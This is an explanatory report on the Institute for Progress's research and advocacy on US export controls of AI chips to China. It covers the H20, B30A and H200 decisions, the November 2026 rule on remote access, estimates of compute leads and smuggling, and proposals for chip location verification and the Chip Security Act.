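# The Institute for Progress and its advocacy for AI chip export controls

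## What is the Institute for Progress, and which chip rules does it try to change?

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a non-partisan think tank in Washington, D.C. Its staff work on how the US government funds science, admits skilled immigrants, permits construction and responds to new technologies. Since 2025 they have argued for limits on the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Their argument starts from compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. The strongest systems need very large numbers of specialised chips, American companies design the best ones, and Chinese factories cannot yet make enough substitutes. The US government has tried to use China's dependence on American chips as leverage through export controls, which are rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them.

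### The organisation and its people

Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney, both former policy directors at the Progressive Policy Institute, launched the Institute for Progress (IFP) on 20 January 2022. In *Progress is a policy choice*, Stapp and Watney (2022) wrote that its mission was to "accelerate scientific, technological, and industrial progress while safeguarding humanity's future". IFP lists five areas of work: metascience (the study of how to fund and organise research), high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology. Emerging technology includes chips, along with rare earths and the brain's cell types.

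Staff at the Institute for Progress (IFP) choose issues that they consider important, tractable and neglected. Tractability probably explains much of their interest in chip rules, since the executive branch can change these rules without a vote in Congress. IFP's report *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, published on 19 October 2026, reflects the same preference for action that doesn't need Congress. Its subtitle claims that existing federal authorities could double the current lead by the end of 2027.

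By its own account, IFP accepts no donations from corporations or foreign governments. It names the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation among its supporters, and most of its funding is not tied to a specific project. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, funded IFP from the start. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress* records a grant of $2,215,000 over 18 months, dated October 2021, for research and advocacy on subjects including immigration policy and scientific research. EA Forum's *Institute for Progress*, a wiki entry, also lists $480,000 from the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It lists further sums from FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried, the grant programme Emergent Ventures, and Patrick and John Collison, who founded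 the payments company Stripe. Some funding is for specific work, such as the climate grant for work on permitting described in Giving Green's *Institute for Progress* (2025).

Watney, one of IFP's founders, left in 2026. Coefficient Giving, one of IFP's first backers, announced in July that he would oversee its work on US AI policy (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). He now directs its AI policy funding.

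The Institute for Progress is a modest organisation, and AI is a modest part of its work. Its *IFP Update* (2026) for May put the total staff at 35, and its *Emerging Technology* lists a research team of seven. That team does not work only on chips. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, covers what governments should do as AI systems take over more of AI research.

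Tim Fist, now IFP's president, led the team as director of emerging technology policy while it wrote most of its chip reports. His staff profile, Institute for Progress' *Tim Fist*, lists earlier jobs as a senior machine learning engineer at Eliiza, an AI software company, and then as head of strategy at Fathom Radiant, which makes AI hardware. He then became a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank where he remains an adjunct. He is also a doctoral candidate in engineering at Oxford, where he studies the security of AI chips, according to ITIF's *Tim Fist*, a biography from another Washington think tank. Fist (2025) testified at a House committee hearing in April 2025 on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had alarmed Washington that winter.

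His main co-authors are Saif Khan, Georgia Adamson, Tao Burga and Arnab Datta. Khan and Adamson write on chip exports, and Burga works on chip security and smuggling. Datta, IFP's director of infrastructure policy, works on how to get data centres and their power supply built.

### Compute, memory and four Nvidia chips

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights by repeatedly running text or other data through the model, measuring the error and adjusting the weights slightly. According to Meta's published figures, training the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. One Nvidia H100, the leading chip of the time, managed roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so a single chip would have needed about 3,000 years. Meta used up to 16,000 of them at once, which cuts the time to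 about ten weeks.

A larger number of weaker chips can therefore make up for having fewer advanced ones, though they need more electricity and networking. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes this point in *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, a set of comments from the council. He says that enough older chips in one data centre can train the most advanced models, and gives this as a reason why the United States had refused to sell even those chips to China.

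Inference is running a trained model, whether to answer a user or to generate data for further training. Its speed is often limited by how fast the chip can read memory. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), the chip must read the model's weights from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory packaged beside the processor. If the weights fill 80 gigabytes, a chip that reads 4,000 gigabytes a second can read them 50 times a second, so one user gets at most 50 tokens a second however fast the chip calculates. An operator who serves many users at once can use each reading of the weights for all of them, and then calculating speed matters again.

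Most of the argument has been over four Nvidia chips, and both quantities are needed to tell them apart. US rules measure calculating speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. The figures below come from Nvidia's specifications, except those for the B30A, which Nvidia never put on sale. The B30A figures are half those of the B300.

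| Chip | What it is | TPP | HBM | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Weakened chip made for China | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | Strong chip of the older Hopper generation | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B30A | Proposed half-size B300 for China | about 30,000 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| B300 | Flagship of late 2025, Blackwell generation | about 60,000 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |

The H200 calculates 6.7 times as fast as the H20 but reads its memory only 1.2 times as fast. The H20 is therefore poor for training but rather good for inference, and a rule based on TPP alone does not capture this. IFP adds up mixed stocks of chips in B300-equivalents, counting each chip by its TPP relative to one B300, so an H200 counts as about 0.26. The unit is convenient, but like TPP, it does not account for memory.

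### US chip rules from 2022 to January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. It decides which goods need a licence, for which destinations and users, and how it will judge applications. A licence requirement is close to a ban when BIS applies a presumption of denial, but it can let many chips through when BIS reviews applications case by case.

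BIS first restricted AI chips for China as a class in October 2022. That rule covered only chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data fast with other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added one for performance relative to the chip's size. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 at which the new rule would have covered a chip of that design. In December 2024 BIS restricted the sale of HBM, but only when sold as a separate component.

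In January 2025, just before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have divided the world into tiers, each with its own licensing terms for advanced chips, and controlled the export of certain model weights. Industry and allied governments protested. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but for the next eighteen months it did not formally remove it. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that this left exporters unsure which parts still applied.

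In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, objected that same week that blocking a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules might buy time but was not a strategy. IFP took the other side in *The H20 Problem*, a report dated 15 April that set out how to prevent the sale of 1.3 million AI chips to China. Nvidia disclosed the licence requirement that day, but officials had told the company about it on 9 April, so the published report cannot have prompted the decision. In July the administration reversed itself and promised licences, and in August it agreed to take 15 per cent of the revenue from the sales. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

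Nvidia next proposed selling the B30A in China. IFP assessed the chip in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, published on 25 October 2025, days before President Trump met Xi Jinping. In early November the White House said it would not allow Blackwell sales to China. IFP published a companion assessment of the H200 on 7 December. The next day Trump announced that Nvidia could sell that chip to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the US government. In January 2026 BIS implemented the decision with a rule that replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review, subject to conditions.

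Within six weeks in late 2025, the government decided one case as IFP wished and the other against it. It is hard to tell from the dates alone how much IFP influenced either decision. McGuire, writing for CFR, thought the H200 decision effectively ended the policy, in place since 2022, of keeping as large an AI lead over China as possible.

### The November 2026 rule

All these controls applied to the movement of chips. They did much less to stop a Chinese company from renting chips over the internet in, say, a Malaysian data centre. On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) released a rule to deal with this remote access. It was an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes it as closing a loophole. Unusually, BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National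 Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

The rule has been in force since 19 November. Morrison Foerster gives the fullest account of its terms and describes four main changes.

- An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one site or across sites that operate as a single system.
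- Advanced chips now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion to China. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, subject to reporting.
- Factories that make or package chips have fewer ways to show that a design from an unapproved company falls outside the controls.
- Most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, is formally gone.

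The threshold of 12 million TPP is low by industry standards, equal to about 200 B300s or 760 H200s. Meta trained Llama 3.1 in 2024 on a cluster with roughly twenty times that much TPP. Unless the supplier had a licence, a Chinese developer could still rent a few hundred chips for research or a small service, but hardly enough to train a leading model. The control also applies after the first sale, so an operator who bought chips for a permitted use needs a licence to turn them over later to a large Chinese customer. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one.

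Morrison Foerster regard the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements as contestable. Those statements may matter a good deal to companies that thought such rentals were lawful. Wang (2026) reports in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has wide discretion over which buyers will need more safeguards. Washington has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad, but the changes that Morrison Foerster list do not include a repeal of the January policy on the H200, so these companies may still be able to buy some American chips.

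The politics around Nvidia had shifted by this time. Its founder, Jensen Huang, had reportedly pressed the White House in 2025 to relax the controls; Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes him as the company's former chief executive. Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that the rule followed increased scrutiny of chip exports after an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia. The allegations are unproven, and the scrutiny may not last. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group's China analysts, describes US policy in December 2026 as caught between bargaining with Beijing over the controls and enforcing them firmly, and says the most likely outcome is something in between.

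The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that the US government should refuse or tightly limit sales of powerful AI chips to China, and it supports this with estimates of how much compute each decision would add in China. It also proposes ways to detect chips smuggled to China through third countries. One is location verification, which estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to a trusted server. Within the United States, IFP has urged the federal government to create Special Compute Zones, where very large AI data centres would get fast permits and help with financing in return for strong security.

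## What does IFP say selling AI chips to China would do, and do its estimates hold?

Between April 2025 and March 2026, IFP published four reports on chip sales to China. Three of them each covered one Nvidia chip: the H20, the B30A and the H200. The last explained how to tell whether a sale to China leaves American customers with fewer chips. All four rest on the premise that Chinese factories can't make enough AI chips, so nearly every chip China buys adds to its compute rather than replacing a Chinese one.

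### The H20 order and the supercomputer rule

By April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s. At about $12,000 each, that is 1.33 million chips, more than China already had. The H20 was slow enough to fall under the TPP limit, but the Institute for Progress argued that the order was probably illegal because a separate rule forbids supplying chips for a "supercomputer" in China.

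US regulations define a supercomputer as a system that performs at least 200,000 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP credited the H20 with 74 trillion such operations a second, so about 2,700 chips would reach the threshold. It estimated that those chips would fill only about 15,000 cubic feet. To stay within the law, the three buyers would have had to spread their order over 494 separate sites. Companies rarely spread chips out like this because large clusters are more efficient than small ones.

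The count of 494 sites is based on the H20's speed in TF32, a format in which Nvidia's chips process 32-bit data at reduced precision. The H20 performs 74 trillion operations per second in TF32 and 44 trillion at full 32-bit precision. Using the lower figure would raise the limit to about 4,500 chips and cut the number of sites to about 290. That number is hardly more plausible than 494, so the argument still holds.

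IFP's evidence that Tencent had already broken the rule is weaker. Tencent's published code mentions H20s in connection with its model Hunyuan-Large, and IFP calculated that 2,700 of them would have needed four to nine months to train it. DeepSeek trained a model of similar size in under two months. But the Tencent instructions cover only fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training, so the code alone doesn't show which chips Tencent used for the main run. IFP also cites an independent analysis.

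Soon after publication, IFP added a note that Nvidia had disclosed a licence requirement on these same grounds, so IFP had apparently read the rule much as the government did. As a lasting fix, IFP also wanted BIS to control chips by memory speed as well as TPP, or to cover any data-centre chip packaged with restricted HBM.

### The B30A and the 31-fold lead

Half the speed sounds like a serious handicap, but a company can buy two B30A chips in place of one B300. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) compares the cost of two clusters with the same total calculating and memory speed. It estimates that an eight-chip B30A server would cost 55 per cent as much as a B300 server, so two would cost 1.1 times as much. Twice as many chips need twice the networking equipment. Energy costs fall to about 0.8 times, because a B300 server draws 2.4 times as much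 power as a B30A server. In a typical training cluster, servers make up 71 per cent of the cost, networking 19 per cent and energy 10 per cent:

0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24

Chinese companies would therefore pay 24 per cent more, which IFP rounds to 20. The least certain input is the server price, which IFP inferred from the prices of H20 and H200 servers. If the B30A server cost 65 per cent as much as the B300 server, the premium would be 38 per cent, and the Chinese government could probably still cover it.

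IFP then estimated how much new compute each country would gain in 2026. It assumed that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents, 4.34 million of them from Nvidia, and that three quarters of whatever they did not sell to China would stay in the United States. It put Chinese production at 167,000. With no sales to China and no smuggling, the United States would gain 5.17 million (0.75 × 6.89 million), 31 times China's 167,000.

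Now suppose that China buys 45 per cent of Nvidia's output and that chipmakers can't expand production to compensate. China gains 0.45 × 4.34 = 1.95 million and has 2.12 million in all. The United States gets 0.75 × (6.89 − 1.95) = 3.70 million, and its lead is 3.70 / 2.12, or about 1.7. The same steps reproduce IFP's other results for fixed supply, in millions of B300-equivalents:

| What China obtains from US firms | China's total | US total | US lead |
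|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.17 | 5.17 | 31 |
| 4% of all output, by smuggling | 0.44 | 4.96 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's output | 1.30 | 4.32 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's output | 2.12 | 3.70 | 1.7 |
| 45% of all US firms' output | 3.27 | 2.84 | 0.9 |

These results depend mostly on how many chips China buys. If China made twice as many chips as IFP assumed, the lead with no sales would halve to about 15, but the lead with 45 per cent sales would fall only from 1.7 to 1.6. If chipmakers could expand supply to meet Chinese orders, the lead with 45 per cent sales would be 2.4 instead of 1.7.

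IFP's purchase shares are therefore the numbers to question. The 26 per cent is the share of revenue Nvidia earned from China before the 2022 controls, which is a reasonable guide. The 45 per cent, which IFP calls its baseline, comes from an analogy with 2024, when China stockpiled chipmaking equipment and several suppliers earned well over 40 per cent of their revenue there. At that share, Chinese buyers would have bought about 3.9 million B30As. At the reported price of $22,500 each, they would have had to spend $88 billion in a single year on the chips alone. That is possible with state help, but 45 per cent is closer to an upper bound than a baseline.

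The figure of 31 is also easy to misread because it covers only chips made in 2026. IFP put the existing American advantage in AI supercomputers at about five to one. The model also doesn't count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad toward China's total.

### The H200 and its two sets of ranges

Six weeks later IFP repeated the exercise for the older H200 in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), which finds that a training cluster built from H200s would cost about 50 per cent more than an equally fast one built from B300s. A company would need 2.25 H200 servers to match one B300 server in 8-bit calculations. Using cloud rental prices as a stand-in for purchase prices, IFP estimates that the servers would cost 1.23 times as much, networking 2.25 times and energy 1.5 times. Weighted as before, these ratios give an overall cost 1.45 times that of the B300 cluster. For inference,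 the H200's performance per dollar ranges from about equal to that of Blackwell chips to five times worse, depending on the task.

Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips cannot. A B300 server is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8 bits, and matching its 4-bit speed with H200s would cost more than four times as much. AI developers had barely begun training with 4-bit numbers in 2025, so IFP gave results for both. It estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the US lead over China in new compute would be 21-fold at 8 bits and 49-fold at 4 bits.

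For unrestricted H200 sales, the summary gives a lead of between 6.7-fold and 1.2-fold. The body gives two ranges, 4.0 to 1.3 and 6.7 to 2.1, and describes both as cases where American companies use 4-bit calculation. That must be a mistake, because the lower range makes sense only if they stay at 8 bits. The summary seems to combine the top of the 4-bit range with the bottom of the 8-bit range, which it gives as 1.2 instead of 1.3. The 0.1 difference is trivial, but someone who reads only the summary would not learn that much of the spread comes from how American companies use their own chips.

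### The January 2026 rule and chips lost to American customers

These scenarios assumed unlimited sales, which the government did not allow. The January 2026 rule covers chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes these chips as just below the frontier. For each product, exports to China may not exceed half the volume the maker has shipped for use in the United States, measured by TPP. An applicant must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

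IFP estimated that the cap would allow between 817,000 and one million chips, nearly all of them H200s. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) estimated the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. IFP added that a million chips would give China about four times as much compute as it could produce itself that year. That doesn't fit IFP's October model, which assumed China would produce 167,000 B300-equivalents. A million H200s are about 264,000 B300-equivalents, only 1.6 times that amount. The multiple would be four if China produced only about 66,000, which is near the bottom of the forecasts.

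BIS gave no method for checking the supply certifications. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (March 2026) offers one that separates existing stock from new production. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. Combined sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, so IFP found only weak public evidence of American demand for this stock. But it noted that H200 rental prices had risen from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour over 2025. Some American buyers might also have wanted the chips at the $27,000 price reportedly offered to Chinese buyers. IFP proposed that BIS settle the question by asking applicants for their private order and price data.

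The evidence on new production is much stronger. Factory capacity for advanced processors, HBM and packaging was fully booked. In March, while Beijing was holding up H200 imports, Nvidia reportedly moved capacity from the H200 to its newest chips for American customers, a direct example of the trade-off. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM and a B200 uses eight of the same kind, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would serve 75,000 B200s. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H200. Each H200 therefore displaces 0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 trillion operations a second of B200 performance, 1.7 times what China gains.

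IFP calls these figures maximums because they assume that memory supply is completely fixed. They also assume that all the missing B200s would have gone to the United States. If American customers would have received only three quarters of them, as in IFP's October model, they would lose about 1.3 times what China gains. With supply fixed, America would therefore still lose more than China gains, but by a smaller margin.

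### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

The main objection is that refusing to sell chips pushes China to make its own and deprives American companies of a huge market. Critics raise it against chip controls in general, not against IFP specifically. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) made this case against the H20 restrictions, which had just cost Nvidia $5.5 billion. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, was making Huawei's Ascend 910 AI chip in 2019. By ITIF's account, US restrictions led Huawei to move production to mainland China, where it had a slightly better version by 2022. ITIF also argued that American chip companies need worldwide sales to fund their next products. Kyle Chan, a China analyst at Brookings, warned in 2025 that controls might soon make it impossible for American chipmakers to win back the Chinese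 market. Jensen Huang argues that tighter controls would waste a chance to keep China dependent on American compute.

IFP answers that Chinese companies can't take over the market because they can't make the chips. Its October report gathers estimates of Huawei's 2025 output that range from 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents, or 1 to 4 per cent of American production. For 2026, it cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which expected a fall to 62,000, and Bloomberg, which expected a rise to 160,000. IFP averaged the two forecasts and added 50 per cent for other Chinese companies to get its figure of 167,000. IFP also says that every Huawei AI chip known to have been taken apart contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, stockpiled before the rules tightened. If so, ITIF's example of successful relocation is a poor one.

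The shortage has two causes. Between 80 and 95 per cent of Huawei's AI chips are reportedly defective, against perhaps 20 to 40 per cent of Nvidia's Blackwells. China also made almost no high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025. IFP expected it to produce 2.2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for about 275,000 of Huawei's best chips, which are equivalent to only 55,000 of Nvidia's B300s. But that is 55 times the 40,000 stacks forecast for 2025, so the reply that China can't meet demand, even if correct for now, may not hold in a few years.

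IFP also answers that Beijing will protect its chipmakers whatever Washington does, so American sales would not shrink their market. In *Back to the Future*, Rhodium Group credits the 2022 controls with greatly speeding up China's drive for self-reliance, but doubts that selling chips now would keep China dependent on American ones.

### What happened in 2026

Beijing restricted the H200 after Washington had approved it, which gave this dispute a rough real-world test. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that China had bought none by mid-May. In July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the up to 100,000 chips that the United States had cleared each company to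 buy, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which carries a Reuters account of a Financial Times report. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the chips outside the mainland, to help Chinese chipmakers.

The US government approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for China out of 3.4 million that companies had sought, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The figures come from government records. House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) announced the release of those records in November. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". If most of the approved chips were H200s, BIS approved more than Nvidia's old stock could supply,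 despite IFP's warning that newly made H200s would fail the supply test.

Roughly, the 20,000 H200s known to have arrived by August equal 5,300 B300s, which would lower the 31-fold lead to 30. If everything BIS approved were H200s and were delivered, the lead would fall to about 13. Even the 3.4 million chips that companies sought would equal at most about 0.9 million B300s, or a fifth of Nvidia's assumed output, which is near IFP's conservative case and far below 45 per cent. Legal sales have mattered much less than IFP feared. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If that is right, legal sales have also mattered less than smuggling, since 20,000 H200s would draw about 0.025 gigawatts by IFP's own power figures.

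IFP was right that Beijing would protect its chipmakers, but it underestimated to what extent. In October 2025, IFP predicted that Chinese restrictions on Nvidia chips would probably be short-lived or be narrowed, because China needed the compute. More than a year later, Beijing was still holding back most H200s.

This seems to support the objection only in part. Brookings blames the controls, arguing that after the H20 affair Chinese officials no longer trusted Washington to keep supplying any chip. That is plausible, but Brookings also compares Beijing's policy with its long exclusion of Visa and Mastercard, which gave a Chinese payment network time to grow and was not provoked by an American export ban. Beijing may well have protected its chipmakers even without the controls, though the controls probably made it act faster and with more determination.

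Huawei's progress is harder to judge. The 2026 output figures are forecasts that differ by more than a factor of two. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written just after the H200 decision, concluded that Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia. Brookings points instead to DeepSeek's V4, a near-frontier model optimised for Huawei's chips. Prices suggest a shortage persists. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports an October tender in which a university paid 437,350 yuan per H200, more than double the $27,000 price of early orders, though one tender is weak evidence.

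In December 2026, Rhodium Group compared the longer-run effects of two American policies. Its ratios divide all the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad, so they are lower than IFP's. Under a policy of deals with Beijing, the American lead peaks at 7-fold in 2027. By 2030 it falls to 5-fold if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly and 3-fold if it grows fast. If Washington enforces controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, the lead in 2027 is 12-fold instead of 6-fold. By 2030 it is 17-fold if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly and 5-fold if it grows fast.

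At any given rate of Chinese growth, strict controls leave the United States further ahead, as IFP says. But if the objection is entirely correct, strict controls produce fast Chinese growth and deals produce slow growth. Both policies would then leave the United States with a 5-fold lead in 2030, and the controls would have given it a large advantage for only a few years. Whether that advantage is worth the lost sales depends on how much those years matter.

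For the long run, IFP proposes restricting the machines and memory China needs to make chips. It wants the United States and its allies to bar all sales to China of immersion deep-ultraviolet lithography tools, which print circuits onto silicon. Under the rules in force when it wrote, the Dutch company ASML could still sell most Chinese buyers an older model capable of making advanced AI processors. IFP also wants sellers of HBM to check their customers more strictly, so that memory doesn't reach Huawei through intermediaries. These measures address the variable that matters most in Rhodium's figures for 2030. They could also spur China to build its own tools, but that would take longer. IFP cites one analyst who thinks China is unlikely to gain a meaningful share of the market for these machines within ten years.

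## How would IFP stop chip smuggling and protect American data centres?

For both problems, IFP proposes that the government give companies something they want if they pay for security they would otherwise neglect. Chipmakers want fewer export restrictions, so IFP would let them sell more chips abroad if the chips have features that reveal their approximate location. AI companies want electricity quickly, so IFP would offer them fast permits if they protect their models from foreign hackers.

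### How many chips reach China illegally

The best-known estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist published it in June 2025 through the Center for a New American Security. They inferred the number from public evidence such as press reports of individual deals, and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At about $25,000 each, 140,000 H100s would cost $3.5 billion.

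Later evidence makes the low end hard to believe. Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate that 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips are in China, which would be about 1.2 million H200s at 1.25 kilowatts per chip. That total covers several years, so it isn't directly comparable with the figure for 2024. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). American officials are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, but nothing has been proved in either case yet.

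Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls.

### Checking where a chip is

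Location verification relies on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server in Singapore sends a signal to a chip and receives the chip's signed reply 2 milliseconds later, the round trip was at most 400 kilometres, so the chip must be within 200 kilometres. A round trip to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer than it is.

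Real replies take longer than this because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay. A chip in its declared location may therefore appear too far away, but even a reply in 20 milliseconds would rule out Shenzhen. Officials could use a slower reply, or the lack of one, to decide which chips to inspect, though it would not prove smuggling. This is useful because BIS has few inspectors.

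The method gives only a rough location. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but it can be too imprecise near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a 2-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would not show which country the chip was in.

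### Burga's conditional controls

IFP's Tao Burga wanted to reward chipmakers for adding such features. His proposal, rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, started from a gap in the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule let each company in a partially restricted country import up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. It set no limit for the country as a whole, so a smuggler could import more by setting up shell companies, which cost a few thousand dollars each.

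Burga would have cut the cap to 200 chips in risky destinations, including India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand, as well as countries that had faced chip controls since 2023. A company there could still import 1,700 chips if BIS had certified them as highly secure. To get the certificate, a chipmaker would have to show that BIS could easily check the chips' location, or that the chips would lose much of their usefulness in a forbidden place. The security features would also have to resist tampering. Burga would not have extended the offer to China or Russia, because a determined state willing to accept the cost might defeat the check.

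Moving 140,000 chips through this exception would take 83 shell companies at the old cap and 700 at the new one. Setting up 700 companies might cost a few million dollars, which is little compared with $3.5 billion worth of chips. The lower cap would therefore deter smugglers mainly by forcing them to make 700 false buyers look real.

BIS never made the change, and it has since removed most of the Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule requires licences in four of the six countries that Burga named, but its exemption depends on where the buyer is headquartered, not on the chip's features. BIS could still offer Burga's trade by waiving the new licence requirement for certified chips. But that would loosen the current controls, and one of Burga's main arguments for his version was that it would not loosen any.

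### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering a requirement instead of a reward. Four Republicans and four Democrats introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. House on 15 May 2025. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone had diverted the chip to a forbidden country.

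Burga thinks a general requirement for location verification is reasonable because advanced chips can already do it. But the bill defines a mechanism broadly enough to include periodic audits at the buyer's site, and Commerce would choose among the options, so the bill could become law without requiring any chip to respond to a signal. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspectors should arrive without warning, as nuclear inspectors do, and that a year is too long. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about inspections is sound.

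The bill would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the spending at $12 million through 2031, about the price of 480 H100s.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The committee had approved it by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, filed a version with the House Rules Committee (2026), which decides what amendments reach the House floor. That version would have Commerce consult industry and outside experts, and report to Congress within 210 days.

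Leaders of both houses then agreed to put the measure into the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The bill would also include a measure barring sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and another restricting sales of chipmaking equipment.

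### Nvidia's objections and its own tracking tool

Nvidia has objected mainly on security grounds, writing in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). But a chip can answer a timing signal without having a kill switch. The objection is stronger against other features that Burga would certify, such as an operating licence that the issuer can revoke, because anyone who took over the licensing system might disable chips in many countries at once. Burga's draft lets a chipmaker qualify with location verification alone, so Nvidia could have avoided that risk.

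Privacy is a smaller problem, because the signal carries none of the customer's data and the reply reveals only a broad area. Regular contact with an outside server would still be awkward for a customer that keeps its most sensitive machines off the internet, which is a good reason for the bill to allow audits as well.

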